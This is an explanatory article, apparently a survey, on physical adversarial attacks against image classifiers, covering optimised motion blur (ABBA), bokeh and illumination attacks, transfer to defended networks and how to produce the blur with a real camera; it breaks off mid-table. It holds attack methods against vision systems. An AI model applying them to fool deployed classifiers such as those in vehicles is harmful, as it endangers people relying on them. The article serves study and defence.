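# Motion blur and adversarial illumination as physical attacks on image classifiers

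## How a camera forms an image and where an attacker can interfere

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "envelope" or "stop sign", to a picture. Motion-blur and adversarial-illumination attacks make it fail by changing how the picture is formed, without editing the finished file. In a motion-blur attack, the attacker moves the camera or the object while the camera is collecting light, which smears the picture. In an illumination attack, the attacker changes the light that falls on the scene, for example with a projector, a laser or a shadow. Research on both grew out of older work on adversarial examples, in which the attacker alters stored pixel values directly, and it still uses most of that work's vocabulary.

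### The classifier and the standard attack

Most current classifiers are neural networks. *VIPA* (Han, Deng and Huang, 2026), a paper on attacks with projectors, writes the output for an image $I$ as a vector $f(I)$ of $N$ probabilities, one for each class on a fixed list. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. Because the list is fixed, even a photograph too blurred for anyone to tell what it shows gets one of these labels.

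In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes an adversarial example as an input that is close to an original sample, by some measure of distance, but changes the model's prediction. A person still recognises the original object. In 2013 two research groups independently found that they could produce such images by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input changes the output fastest.

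Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the attack the form that most later work uses:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the classifier's weights. The loss $L$ grows as the probability of the correct label falls. The change $\delta$ has one entry for every pixel and colour channel, and the attacker looks for the $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible while its norm, a measure of its size, stays at or below $\epsilon$. The $\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single entry. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) lists two common alternatives: $L_2$, the Euclidean distance between the two images, and $L_0$, the number of pixels that differ.

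A threat model specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the classifier. The limit on the size of the change is called the budget. In the pixel-norm threat model above, the budget is $\epsilon$, typically 8/255. Image files usually store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value of each pixel by up to eight steps, about 3 percent of the range. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers trained to withstand such attacks. The ranking uses 8/255 for the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

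Two methods of solving the problem are common in the literature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)$, which moves every entry by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and brings the result back within the budget after each one. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The attack remains effective. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey labels 93.6 percent of ordinary test images correctly and 75.28 percent under a standard battery of attacks.

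An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the label the attacker chose beforehand. Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the answers, or build the attack on a different model and hope it also works on the real one, which is called transfer. (Guesmi and colleagues class transfer as a "grey-box" attack, while NIST counts it as a black-box method.) According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Submitting that many is easy when uploading files, but takes much more work when each query means moving a lamp or a camera and taking another photograph, so transfer is appealing for physical attacks.

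Attacks are usually scored by their attack success rate, which *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines as the number of adversarial examples that succeed divided by the number tried. This definition doesn't specify how to count images that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. In 14 of its 100 simulated scenes, the detector missed the object before any attack began. Counting those scenes as successes would credit the attacker with failures caused by fog or distance. The problem is worse for blur and lighting than for faint pixel noise, because a long enough blur or a dark enough room makes a classifier fail without any optimisation. The success rate of an optimised blur therefore means little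 unless it is compared with that of an ordinary blur of the same length.

### From light to pixel

Light from a source reaches a surface, and the surface sends part of it back. The lens directs some of that light onto the sensor, which adds up whatever arrives during the exposure, the interval in which it collects light for one image. The camera then converts the sum into a stored number. For a pixel $p$:

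$$I(p) = g\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T E\big(s_t(p),\,t\big)\; R\big(s_t(p)\big)\; dt\right)$$

Here $s_t(p)$ is the scene point whose light lands on pixel $p$ at time $t$. $E$ is the illumination at that point, already reduced for the angle at which the light strikes the surface. $R$ is the reflectance, the fraction of light that the surface returns. $T$ is the exposure time, and $g$ is the camera response, the curve that turns collected light into a pixel value.

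The formula combines two standard pieces. The average over time inside a response curve comes from *Deep Multi-scale Convolutional Neural Network for Dynamic Scene Deblurring* (Nah, Kim and Lee, 2016), which used it to make realistic blurred pictures for training a program that removes blur. The paper replaced the integral with the average of 7 to 13 successive frames filmed at 240 frames per second. The product of light and reflectance is the usual model in work on separating the two, for instance in *Albedo Drift* (2026). Dividing by $T$ is a convenience. In a real camera, as modeled in *DiffPhysCam* (Chen, Batagoda and Negrut, 2025), the collected energy grows in proportion to the exposure time and shrinks with the square of the aperture number, so a longer exposure also gives a brighter picture unless the photographer compensates.

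The response curve $g$ affects how bright a blurred pixel is in the stored image. Manufacturers rarely publish it, and Nah and colleagues use the common approximation $g(x) = x^{1/2.2}$. Suppose a pixel receives light from a white surface for half the exposure and from a black one for the other half. The average light is 0.5, and the stored value is $0.5^{1/2.2} \approx 0.73$, or about 186 on the scale to 255. Averaging the two stored values directly, 255 and 0, gives about 128, a visibly darker grey. *Towards Real-World Video Deblurring by Exploring Blur Formation Process* (2022) gives this error as one reason why deblurring programs trained on artificial blur do badly on real photographs.

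Motion affects $s_t(p)$. If nothing moves, the pixel receives light from the same scene point throughout the exposure, and the integral reduces to $E$ times $R$. If the camera slides sideways so that ten neighbouring scene points pass over the pixel, the pixel records their average. When every pixel follows the same path, a single set of weights that sum to one, called the blur kernel, describes the whole blur. If an object moves in front of a still camera, only the object smears, and pixels along its edge receive light from the object for part of the exposure and from the background for the rest. Nah and colleagues show the two cases side by side. Averaging frames of a walking person leaves the background almost sharp, while applying a single kernel to the whole picture blurs the background too, as if the camera had shaken. An attacker may be able to cause motion blur without moving anything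 by hand, because sound can disturb a camera's stabilisation system. This attack is named Poltergeist, and *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes it as its model.

An illumination attack changes $E$ but not $s_t(p)$. The attacker's lamp adds its own $E$ to the room's, and the extra signal at the sensor is that contribution multiplied by $R$. A pale card that reflects 80 percent of the light therefore returns sixteen times as much of the beam as black rubber that reflects 5 percent. The camera model of Han and colleagues cuts off all values above the maximum, so extra light has no effect on a pixel that is already at full white.

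A change of light can mislead a classifier, even though people hardly notice most such changes, partly because each pixel depends on the product $E \times R$. If the illumination is halved and the reflectance doubled, every pixel stays the same. *Radiometry and Reflectance*, a computer-vision lecture by Nayar, calls the interpretation of image intensity "under-constrained" because illumination, surface orientation and reflectance all affect one measured number. A classifier receives only that number, so any regularity it has learned about which patterns come from surfaces and which from light is inferred from its training pictures. An attacker who controls the light can aim for cases where that inference is wrong.

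The product form holds only for matte surfaces. Shiny ones add highlights, for which *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) includes a separate term. For colour cameras, the formula applies to the red, green and blue channels separately, and *Albedo Drift* points out that this is exact only when each channel responds to a narrow band of wavelengths. With broader channels and light of changing colour, it is an approximation, which matters when the attacker uses a coloured beam.

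The pixel-norm attack acts outside the formula, adding $\delta$ to $I(p)$ after the camera has produced the image, so the attacker needs access to the file or to the data on its way to the classifier. Guesmi and colleagues use this point to separate digital from physical attacks, since a physical attacker controls the camera's surroundings but not the sensor or what comes after it. Such an attacker cannot simply raise one pixel by eight steps and lower its neighbour by eight, because motion mixes neighbouring scene points and added light reaches the pixel only through the surface, the lens and the response curve.

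### Why researchers turned to blur and light

The obvious way to take pixel noise into the physical world is to print it. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) did so early on, using an office printer and a phone camera in normal indoor lighting, then giving the cropped photographs to a classifier. Guesmi and colleagues note that such printed images can still deceive classifiers, but the effect is fragile. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed the same procedure with six images and noise budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. The classifier correctly labelled the photographed prints that carried ordinary FGSM and PGD noise. The attack worked only when it computed its loss from the model's predictions on the photographed prints. It then drove accuracy to zero in many cases, but the resulting images worked poorly as attacks when used as digital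 files. Six images is a small sample, and the printer caused most of the damage to the noise. Still, the general pattern agrees with other work. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), on traffic signs, states that physical attacks need substantially larger changes than digital ones.

Larger changes are easier to see, so an attacker outside the computer wants a large change that looks ordinary. Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) make this case for motion blur in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*. Optimised noise hardly ever occurs in nature, and a sticker on a road sign is plainly somebody's work, but blur, shadows, glare and coloured lamps are common in photographs. There is some evidence that real attackers also prefer ordinary-looking changes. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples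 that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images rather than optimising them. Those were digital edits, so the study does not show that anyone has shaken a camera on purpose, but it does suggest that attackers use crude, natural-looking changes when there is money to be made.

Blur and odd lighting also occur without an attacker and can cause the same failures, and Guo and colleagues present their work partly as a warning about reliability. Attacks and reliability need different measurements, though. A search for the worst blur within a set limit can establish that a harmful blur exists, but not how often a shaky hand will produce it.

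### Stored image, simulation, real camera

Papers on these attacks report success rates from three settings, often under the same word, "physical".

Attacks most often alter the stored image. A researcher takes a sharp photograph from a dataset and computes how it would look blurred or relit. This takes little compute and scales to thousands of images, and gradients are available throughout. But the file holds only the output of the formula, so the researcher has to guess what lay behind a moving object and the separate values of $E$ and $R$. The response curve also introduces errors if the researcher doesn't undo it first. A successful attack shows that the classifier fails on the computed image, but not that a camera could take that image.

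A simulation goes further by using a rendering program, often a game engine, to model a three-dimensional scene with known depths, surfaces and lamps. A virtual camera can move through the scene on an exact path. The quality of the evidence depends on how much the program simulates. Phute and colleagues criticise the common shortcut of rendering the scene with a blank placeholder and pasting the adversarial patch's pattern onto the finished frame. The scene's light then doesn't affect the pattern, and placement errors of a couple of pixels make it look different from frame to frame, so researchers overestimate the attack's strength. Virtual cameras are simplified too. Even the simulator of Chen and colleagues, which they calibrated against a real camera, leaves out lens flare and veiling glare (the haze that a bright source spreads across a picture), which may be the effects that matter most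 for an attack with a strong light.

Physics supplies every term of the formula only when a test uses a real camera, but such tests tend to be small and loosely controlled. In the 2016 print experiment, the researchers took the photographs by hand without carefully controlling lighting, angle or distance, which makes the test realistic but hard to repeat exactly. Results from one setting also can't be assumed to hold in another. Phute and colleagues tested three published camouflage attacks on vehicles in simulation, and all three weakened under changing weather and continuous camera movement. Unusually, Guo and colleagues tested their motion-blur attack, ABBA, in all three settings: on dataset photographs, in a simulated neighbourhood of parked cars, and with a mobile phone pointed at a cup.

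## Searching for the motion blur that fools a classifier

Random blur often leaves a classifier's answer unchanged, so an attacker has to search for blurs that change it. Guo and colleagues do this with the same kind of optimisation that produces adversarial pixel noise. Their motion-based adversarial blur attack (ABBA) expresses the blurred picture as a formula with adjustable numbers, then uses the classifier's gradient to adjust them. The attacker needs one sharp photograph and white-box access to one network.

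### A separate kernel for every pixel

An ordinary blur applies one kernel to the whole picture. The simplest version of the attack, which Guo and colleagues call ABBA-pixel, gives each pixel $p$ a kernel of its own:

$$x'_p=\sum_{q\in\mathcal{N}(p)} k_{pq}\,x_q$$

Here $x_q$ is the original colour of pixel $q$, $\mathcal{N}(p)$ is a set of $N$ pixels that includes $p$ itself, and $k_{pq}$ is the weight of $q$ in the new colour of $p$. If every pixel has the same bell-shaped kernel, the formula gives Gaussian blur, and a disc-shaped kernel gives the blur of a lens that is out of focus. The attacker instead chooses the weights that make the classifier's loss $J$ as large as possible, under three constraints on every kernel:

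$$\|k_p\|_0\le m,\qquad \max_q k_{pq}=k_{pp},\qquad \sum_q k_{pq}=1$$

The first constraint limits the number of non-zero weights to $m$. When $m=1$, only the pixel's own weight remains and it must equal 1, so the picture doesn't change. The second makes the pixel's own weight the largest. This is a loose requirement, because fifteen equal weights satisfy it even though the pixel then keeps only a fifteenth of its own colour. The third stops the blur from brightening or darkening the picture overall. The usual way to enforce it is a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. Because the weights are positive, the new colour always lies between the colours of the pixels in the set.

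Take a row of three grey pixels with values 200, 100 and 40, and blur the middle one. Its own weight must be at least as large as either neighbour's, so the attacker can raise it to at most 150 (half of 200 plus half of 100) or lower it to 70 (half of 100 plus half of 40). The classifier's gradient determines which way it goes. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial k_{pq}}=g_p\cdot x_q$$

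where $g_p$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the blurred colour of pixel $p$. If a brighter pixel would raise the loss, weight moves towards the brighter neighbours, and otherwise towards the darker ones.

The result looks like noise because the gradient changes sign erratically from one pixel to the next and each kernel is independent, so one pixel can take colour from its left while the pixel beside it takes colour from its right. A picture 300 pixels on a side has 90,000 kernels with 15 weights each, which gives the attacker control of 1.35 million numbers. The attack is still weaker than free pixel noise on a plain sky, where the weights have no effect because all the neighbours have the same colour. Wherever there is texture or an edge, the attacker can raise or lower pixel values almost freely, creating a pattern that no moving camera would produce.

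### One motion for the object, another for the background

Neighbouring points on a moving car travel together, and ABBA proper builds this in. A ready-made network called PoolNet first finds the salient object, roughly the thing in the picture that catches the eye, and returns a mask $S$ that equals 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the photograph by $S$ leaves a layer with only the object, and multiplying it by $1-S$ leaves the background. The program slides each layer along a straight line in $N$ equal steps and takes a weighted average of the shifted copies:

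$$x'_p=\sum_{i=1}^{N}k_{p,i}\Big[T_{i\theta_o/N}(x\odot S)+T_{i\theta_b/N}\big(x\odot(1-S)\big)\Big]_p$$

$T_v$ shifts a picture by the vector $v$, and $\odot$ multiplies two pictures pixel by pixel. The vectors $\theta_o$ and $\theta_b$ are the total shifts of the object and the background. Their horizontal and vertical components are measured as fractions of the image size, and none may exceed a fixed limit. The weights now apply to the same position in $N$ shifted copies. Successive shifts bring neighbouring scene points to that position, so the average is still a blur, stretched along the line of motion.

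The three constraints still apply, and Guo and colleagues also require all pixels in the same region to share one kernel. This leaves the attacker 34 numbers to choose instead of more than a million, with 15 weights for each of two kernels and two components for each of two shifts. Sharing also makes the gradient less useful to the attacker. The derivative for a shared weight adds up the contributions from every pixel in the region, so most of the erratic differences between pixels cancel, leaving only changes that a whole smeared copy of the object or background can produce.

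Each weight can be read as the share of the exposure that the object spends at one point on its path. Equal weights correspond to constant speed, while unequal ones would require the object to slow down and speed up at the right moments within a fraction of a second. Guo and colleagues concede that the optimised weights may not exist in the real world, and in their trials with a moving camera they fixed every weight at $1/N$. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026), on attacks against programs that follow objects through video, instead derives the weights from the motion of a camera that sound sets vibrating hundreds of times within one exposure. The camera moves slowest at the two ends of its swing and fastest through the middle, so the kernel is U-shaped whatever the frequency. Ten shifted copies of the image approximate it well enough, and the attacker optimises the vibration instead of the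 individual weights.

ABBA's formula departs from optics in two other ways. First, it adds the object and background layers without placing either in front. As written, it adds the two colours where the shifted object overlaps the background, and it leaves the copy black where the object has moved away and no background has moved in. A real object would hide the background behind it and reveal the background it moves away from. Second, the formula averages stored pixel values instead of light, so it has the same response-curve error as artificial blur in general.

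### The gradient loop

Guo and colleagues search for the weights and shifts as follows:

1. Compute the mask $S$ with PoolNet.
2. Set both shifts to zero and put each kernel's whole weight on the pixel's own position, so that the starting image is the original photograph.
3. Compute the blurred image from the formula.
4. Run the classifier on it and take the gradient of the loss with respect to every blurred pixel.
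5. Carry that gradient back through the average and the shifts, which gives a derivative for each weight and each shift component.
6. Change the weights and shifts by a fixed step size in the direction that raises the loss.
7. Return to step 3 until the classifier gives a wrong label or the allowed iterations run out.

Step 5 needs the picture to change smoothly with the shift. If the program could shift a picture only by whole pixels, a slightly larger shift would usually change nothing, and the derivative would be zero. ABBA therefore shifts the layers with a spatial transformer, a network component that interpolates between pixels and lets gradients through. At the start all $N$ copies coincide, so only a change in the shifts can alter the picture. Moving weight from one copy to another has no effect until the copies have spread apart.

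The procedure is close to projected gradient descent, but it adjusts blur parameters instead of pixels. The code that Guo and colleagues released replaces the projected-gradient file in Foolbox, a public library of attacks. The paper gives step sizes of 0.04 for the kernels and 1.5 for the shifts. These values are probably swapped, since the loop runs ten times, and in the main experiment 0.04 is a tenth of the shift limit and 1.5 is a tenth of the kernel limit.

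The loop starts from a single point and takes few steps, without the many random restarts that Mądry and colleagues used to test PGD, so ABBA may miss a harmful blur that exists within the limits. The loop also stops at the first wrong label, so a successful image may be only just past the point where the source network's label changes. Stopping there keeps the blur short but probably makes it less likely to fool a different network.

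### Success on stored images

Guo and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 photographs, similar to ImageNet's, from the NeurIPS 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences. They ran the search for 10 iterations on the classifier Inception-v3, allowing at most 15 non-zero weights per kernel and a maximum shift of 0.4 of the image size. They then tried the resulting images on three other networks that had no special protection.

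The comparison includes two noise attacks. MI-FGSM repeats the fast gradient sign method and keeps a running average of past gradients to steady its direction. TI-DIM is designed to transfer to other classifiers. It randomly resizes and pads the image during the search and optimises the noise over many shifted copies. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Attack, built on Inception-v3 | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Xception |
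|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 65.6 | 31.2 | 29.7 | 33.5 |
| ABBA, one kernel per pixel | 89.2 | 65.5 | 65.8 | 71.2 |
| ABBA, same motion for whole image | 62.4 | 29.8 | 28.8 | 34.1 |
| ABBA, object only | 21.0 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| ABBA, background only | 30.9 | 11.6 | 10.1 | 12.9 |
| Gaussian blur | 34.7 | 22.7 | 18.4 | 26.1 |
| Defocus blur | 30.0 | 16.8 | 11.1 | 18.8 |
| MI-FGSM (noise) | 97.8 | 47.1 | 46.4 | 47.7 |
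| TI-DIM (noise) | 98.5 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 61.3 |

On Inception-v3, the source network, ABBA fools the classifier almost twice as often as Gaussian blur but much less often than the noise attacks, which succeed nearly every time. Requiring all pixels in a region to move together lowers the success rate from 89.2 to 65.6 percent. Inception-v3 was the hardest of the four networks for ABBA to fool. When Guo and colleagues ran the search on the others, it succeeded on 74.9 percent of images for Inception-v4, 71.6 percent for Inception-ResNet-v2 and 73.1 percent for Xception.

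The comparison with Gaussian and defocus blur is less closely matched than it appears. The researchers set all three methods to "15", but this is the standard deviation for Gaussian blur, the kernel size for defocus blur, and the number of weights for ABBA, whose shift can spread them over up to 40 percent of the picture. The table also lacks the natural control, motion blur of the same length in a random direction.

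In a test closer to such a control, Guo and colleagues ran the loop with every weight fixed at $1/N$, so that it optimised the direction and length of the two motions but not their timing. The success rate on Inception-v3 fell from 65.3 percent with full ABBA to 36.4 percent, hardly better than the 34.7 percent for plain Gaussian blur. It also fell from 31.1 to 20.8 percent on Inception-v4 and from 30.0 to 18.5 percent on Inception-ResNet-v2. Most of ABBA's advantage comes from the unequal weights, which are the hardest part to reproduce with a real camera.

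Separating the object from the background matters much less. Applying the same motion to the whole image lowers the attack's success rate by about three percentage points on Inception-v3 and by six to eight on the other three source networks. Blurring only the object or only the background lowers it far more, perhaps because a classifier can often recognise a sharp object on a blurred background or guess a blurred object from sharp surroundings, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

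Guo and colleagues varied the number of weights from 5 to 50 and the maximum shift from zero to the full image size. Success rose with both, peaking at 94.8 percent on Inception-v3 and between 68 and 73 percent on the three other networks, but the blur also became steadily easier to see. They looked at the blurred images and chose 15 weights and a maximum shift of 0.4 as a compromise. Motion at about 45 degrees worked best, mainly because the limit applies separately to horizontal and vertical shifts, which allows a longer diagonal path.

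ABBA also fooled a small handwritten-digit classifier that had its own spatial transformer, a component designed to correct for shifts and similar distortions. The attack succeeded more often as the limits increased.

### Transfer and defended networks

An ABBA blur built on Inception-v3 fools Inception-v4 about half as often as it fools Inception-v3. The same is true of MI-FGSM, so ABBA has no particular advantage in transfer between undefended networks. The per-pixel version keeps nearly three quarters of its success. It almost matches TI-DIM, the state of the art when the paper appeared, and beats it on Xception, with 71.2 percent against 61.3. Optimising only the location of a blur transfers very badly. One baseline applied a fixed Gaussian blur to the region where it did the most damage, and its success rate fell from 34.7 percent on Inception-v3 to 3.6 percent on Inception-v4.

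The ranking changes when the networks are defended. Guo and colleagues tested two versions of Inception-v3 and one of Inception-ResNet-v2, all trained partly on images with adversarial noise. A fourth defence, HGD, which had won the defence side of the 2017 competition, removes noise from an image before classifying it. The attacker again had access only to the ordinary Inception-v3.

| Attack, built on Inception-v3 | Inception-v3, noise-trained (first) | Inception-v3, noise-trained (second) | Inception-ResNet-v2, noise-trained | HGD |
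|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 46.6 | 48.7 | 41.2 | 31.0 |
| ABBA, one kernel per pixel | 69.8 | 72.5 | 68.0 | 63.1 |
| Gaussian blur | 23.6 | 23.8 | 19.3 | 16.9 |
| MI-FGSM (noise) | 20.5 | 17.4 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| TI-DIM (noise) | 46.9 | 47.1 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Training on noise makes MI-FGSM much less effective. It fools the ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2 on 46.4 percent of images and the noise-trained version on 9.5 percent. ABBA's success rate instead rises from 29.7 to 41.2 percent, so the training seems to have made this network more sensitive to optimised blur. The rate for plain Gaussian blur hardly changes, from 18.4 to 19.3 percent. One pair of networks is weak evidence for a general rule, but it shows that resistance to noise does not always carry over to blur.

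The claim that blur gets past defences better than noise holds for most noise attacks but not for the best one, TI-DIM. TI-DIM was level with ABBA on the first noise-trained network, slightly behind on the next two and clearly ahead on HGD, where it scored 38.3 percent to ABBA's 31.0. Guo and colleagues tested two more defences from the competition, with similar results. On one that randomly resizes and pads its input, ABBA scored 36.7 percent and TI-DIM 36.8. On the other, an ensemble of noise-trained networks that also distorts its input, ABBA scored 38.5 percent and TI-DIM 41.4. Only the per-pixel version of ABBA, which looks like noise, beat TI-DIM on every defence.

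ABBA appears to do much better than TI-DIM on three networks from a later defence that suppresses noise in the network's internal features, scoring about 65 percent against 40 to 46 percent. These figures should be treated with caution because the paper leaves two patterns unexplained. On the first of the three networks, six noise attacks of very different strength all scored between 39.0 and 40.0 percent. ABBA applied only to the background also scored around 44 percent on these three networks, though it fooled the other six defended networks on only about one image in a hundred. Some rows of the results may include images that the networks mislabel without any attack.

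To find out why blur transfers between networks, Guo and colleagues looked for the part of each attacked image that caused the error. For a given network, this was the smallest and smoothest region that lowers the correct label's score when copied from the attacked image into the original. The region was similar across all four undefended networks with ABBA but differed between them with FGSM and MI-FGSM, and images with more consistent regions tended to transfer better. This suggests that an optimised blur damages features that many networks rely on. The analysis does not settle which attack transfers best, because it found ABBA ahead of MI-FGSM, while the main results on undefended networks put ABBA behind. For this analysis, the researchers had reimplemented the noise attacks on ABBA's own software.

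### Judging whether the blur looks natural

In noise attacks, the norm of the change measures how visible it is. This measure fails for blur because it compares each pixel with the one at the same position in the original. If a picture shifts sideways by three pixels, it looks practically the same, but the pixels along every edge change, which makes the norm large. Guo and colleagues reject pixel norms for this reason, along with PSNR and SSIM, two common similarity scores that also compare aligned positions.

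They used BRISQUE instead, a "no-reference" quality score computed from the finished picture alone. BRISQUE compares each pixel's brightness with its surroundings and collects statistics on the differences, which follow regular patterns in undistorted photographs. A formula fitted to human ratings converts departures from those patterns into a score, where lower means more natural. For each attack, they varied the settings to produce success rates from low to high and averaged the BRISQUE scores of the images that fooled the network.

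ABBA's average score stayed low as its success rate rose, while the other methods' pictures got worse. In fooling other networks, however, TI-DIM and a related noise attack scored about the same as ABBA at low success rates and better at higher ones. An attacker who relies on transfer and wants a high success rate would therefore get a more natural-looking picture from noise, at least by this score.

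BRISQUE doesn't compare a blurred picture with the original photograph, so it cannot show whether a person would still recognise the object. A smooth smear with no recognisable content could have unremarkable statistics, but it would not count as an adversarial example. The score also can't show whether any motion would produce the blur. The paper's own results hint that BRISQUE is insensitive to some loss of quality. Guo and colleagues observed by eye that ABBA's pictures got gradually worse as they loosened the limits to raise the success rate, but the BRISQUE curve stays low as success rises. The comparison doesn't include a test in which people name the objects in the blurred pictures, which would measure recognisability directly.

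### Later searches over blur

Several later attacks keep the idea of optimising a blur but change the numbers that the attacker controls. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Natural & Adversarial Bokeh Rendering via Circle-of-Confusion Predictive Network*, turned to bokeh, the soft background that a camera produces when it focuses on something near. In a simple lens model, a point at distance $D$ spreads into a disc of radius

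$$r=\frac{A}{2}\cdot\frac{f}{D}\cdot\frac{|D-P|}{P-f}$$

where $A$ is the width of the aperture, $f$ the focal length and $P$ the distance in focus. Huang and colleagues trained a network to render this effect from a sharp photograph and a depth map, a second picture that records how far away each point is. Their attack, AdvBokeh, leaves the photograph and the renderer alone and optimises small changes to the depth map.

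They used the same 2017 images and also reported the effect of ordinary bokeh. ResNet-50, another standard classifier, labelled 92.3 percent of the sharp photographs correctly, 86.4 percent with ordinary bokeh and 4.6 percent with optimised bokeh. Almost all of ResNet-50's loss of accuracy therefore comes from the search. Very little of this effect transfers to other networks, since the pictures optimised against ResNet-50 reduced the accuracy of three others by only 11 or 12 points more than ordinary bokeh did.

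The depth changes were so small that this result may have little to do with optics. The basic attack altered no depth value by more than 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would normally leave the blur almost unchanged under the lens formula. The attack more likely exploits the rendering network, which, like a classifier, can turn a tiny change in its input into a disproportionate change in its output. Huang and colleagues also tried smoothing the depth change, but this version needed a larger limit of 0.008 to bring ResNet-50 to 5.4 percent and transferred less well.

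Nan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a much simpler search in *NAPPure*, a paper mainly about a defence. One kernel blurs the whole picture, starting as a uniform 5-by-5 average with every weight at 0.04. A strong automatic variant of projected gradient descent then adjusts each weight up or down by at most 0.025. On 512 CIFAR-10 test images, an undefended classifier's accuracy fell from 96.7 to 9.6 percent, no better than guessing among ten classes. On 512 images of traffic signs, accuracy fell less, from 95.1 to 57.4 percent. On ImageNet, with a 15-by-15 kernel, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.8 to 11.3 percent.

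These are the most striking results for an optimised blur of stored images since ABBA, because the attacker controls only 25 weights on the small images and 225 on the large ones. But the accuracies reflect both the uniform blur the attack starts from and the attacker's changes to it. A uniform 5-by-5 blur is already severe on a CIFAR-10 picture, which is only 32 pixels wide, and Nan and colleagues do not report the classifiers' accuracy under that blur alone. The stated limit also doesn't require the weights to sum to one, so the attacker may be able to darken or brighten the picture while blurring it. In the ImageNet kernel, each uniform weight is 1/225, or about 0.004, so a change of 0.025 can take it well below zero. A negative weight subtracts light, which camera motion cannot do.

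*Video Motion Blur Attack via Grad Weighted and Discrete Fusion* (2025) extends adversarial motion blur to classifiers that recognise actions in video. The attacker can infer from neighbouring frames how things actually move, whereas an attacker using ABBA has only a single still and must invent the motion.

All of these attacks compute a new blur for each picture. In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) tested whether a single filter could work on every picture. They trained filters of 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 weights on up to 3,000 photographs and tested them on 5,000 others, adding each filtered picture to the original. The 3-by-3 filters fooled three standard ImageNet networks on 30 to 80 percent of images. With only 100 training photographs, they fooled VGG-13, an older network, on 56 percent of images, compared with 27 percent for a conventional edge filter of equal strength. At the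 stronger of two settings, a filter trained on VGG-13 fooled the other two networks about as often as the filters trained for them.

The weights in these filters alternate between positive and negative, so the filters are not blurs, and their effect is closer to exaggerating fine texture. At the weaker setting, the attacked ResNet-50 labelled 39 percent of the misclassified pictures "window screen". Warnecke and Rieck state that blurring filters cannot match this success at the same PSNR, which suggests that a blur is a weaker attack because it can only average. But Guo and colleagues rejected PSNR as a measure for blur because it penalizes displaced edges even when a viewer would hardly notice them. The gap could be smaller if the filters were compared at equal visibility to a person.

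## Producing the blur with a real camera

To reproduce ABBA's unequal weights with a real camera, an attacker would have to vary the camera's speed during the exposure. With 15 weights and an exposure of 1/30 second, the speed would have to change about every two milliseconds, which is too fast to do by hand.

In their tests with a moving camera, Guo and colleagues therefore used equal weights, which means constant speed. They also gave the object and the background the same shift, because moving the camera shifts the whole picture. The attacker then controls only two numbers, the horizontal and vertical parts of that shift. A conference reviewer objected to the assumption of constant speed and saw a clear difference between the computed blur and real motion blur. Guo and colleagues replied that objects often move at constant speed over such a short time, for example when someone is walking.

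### From pixel shift to camera travel

The search returns a shift across the picture, which the attacker has to convert into a distance in the street or room. If the camera slides sideways by a distance $d$ while facing an object at distance $Z$, the object's image moves by

$$s=\frac{F\,d}{Z}$$

pixels, where $F$ is the focal length expressed in pixels. For a camera with a 90-degree field of view and a picture 1,000 pixels wide, $F$ is 500. To smear a car ten metres away over 50 pixels, or 5 percent of the picture's width, this camera has to travel one metre. Covering that distance in 1/30 second takes a speed of 108 kilometres per hour. For a cup half a metre away, five centimetres is enough. The attacker also has to know $Z$ and $F$, which Guo and colleagues propose to get from a depth-sensing camera and calibration software.

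The formula conflicts with the assumption that object and background shift together. When the camera slides, near things move further across the picture than distant ones, so while the car smears over 50 pixels, a house 30 metres away smears over only 17. Guo and colleagues slid the camera, but turning it would avoid this problem. A turn of $\theta$ radians moves the middle of the picture by about $F\theta$ pixels at any distance, so a turn of just under six degrees would smear both car and house over 50 pixels.

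### Simulated cars and a real cup

Guo and colleagues ran their main test in a neighbourhood with 70 cars in the simulator AirSim, which supplied the depths. For each car, they chose a viewpoint from which Inception-v3 labelled it correctly, took a sharp picture and computed a harmful shift. They then took a series of pictures as they moved the camera along the corresponding straight line, and averaged them. The table gives the attack success rates in percent for the computed blurs and for the averaged pictures. In both cases, the search used only Inception-v3.

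| Blurred image | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed from the sharp picture | 97.6 | 87.8 | 82.9 | 90.2 |
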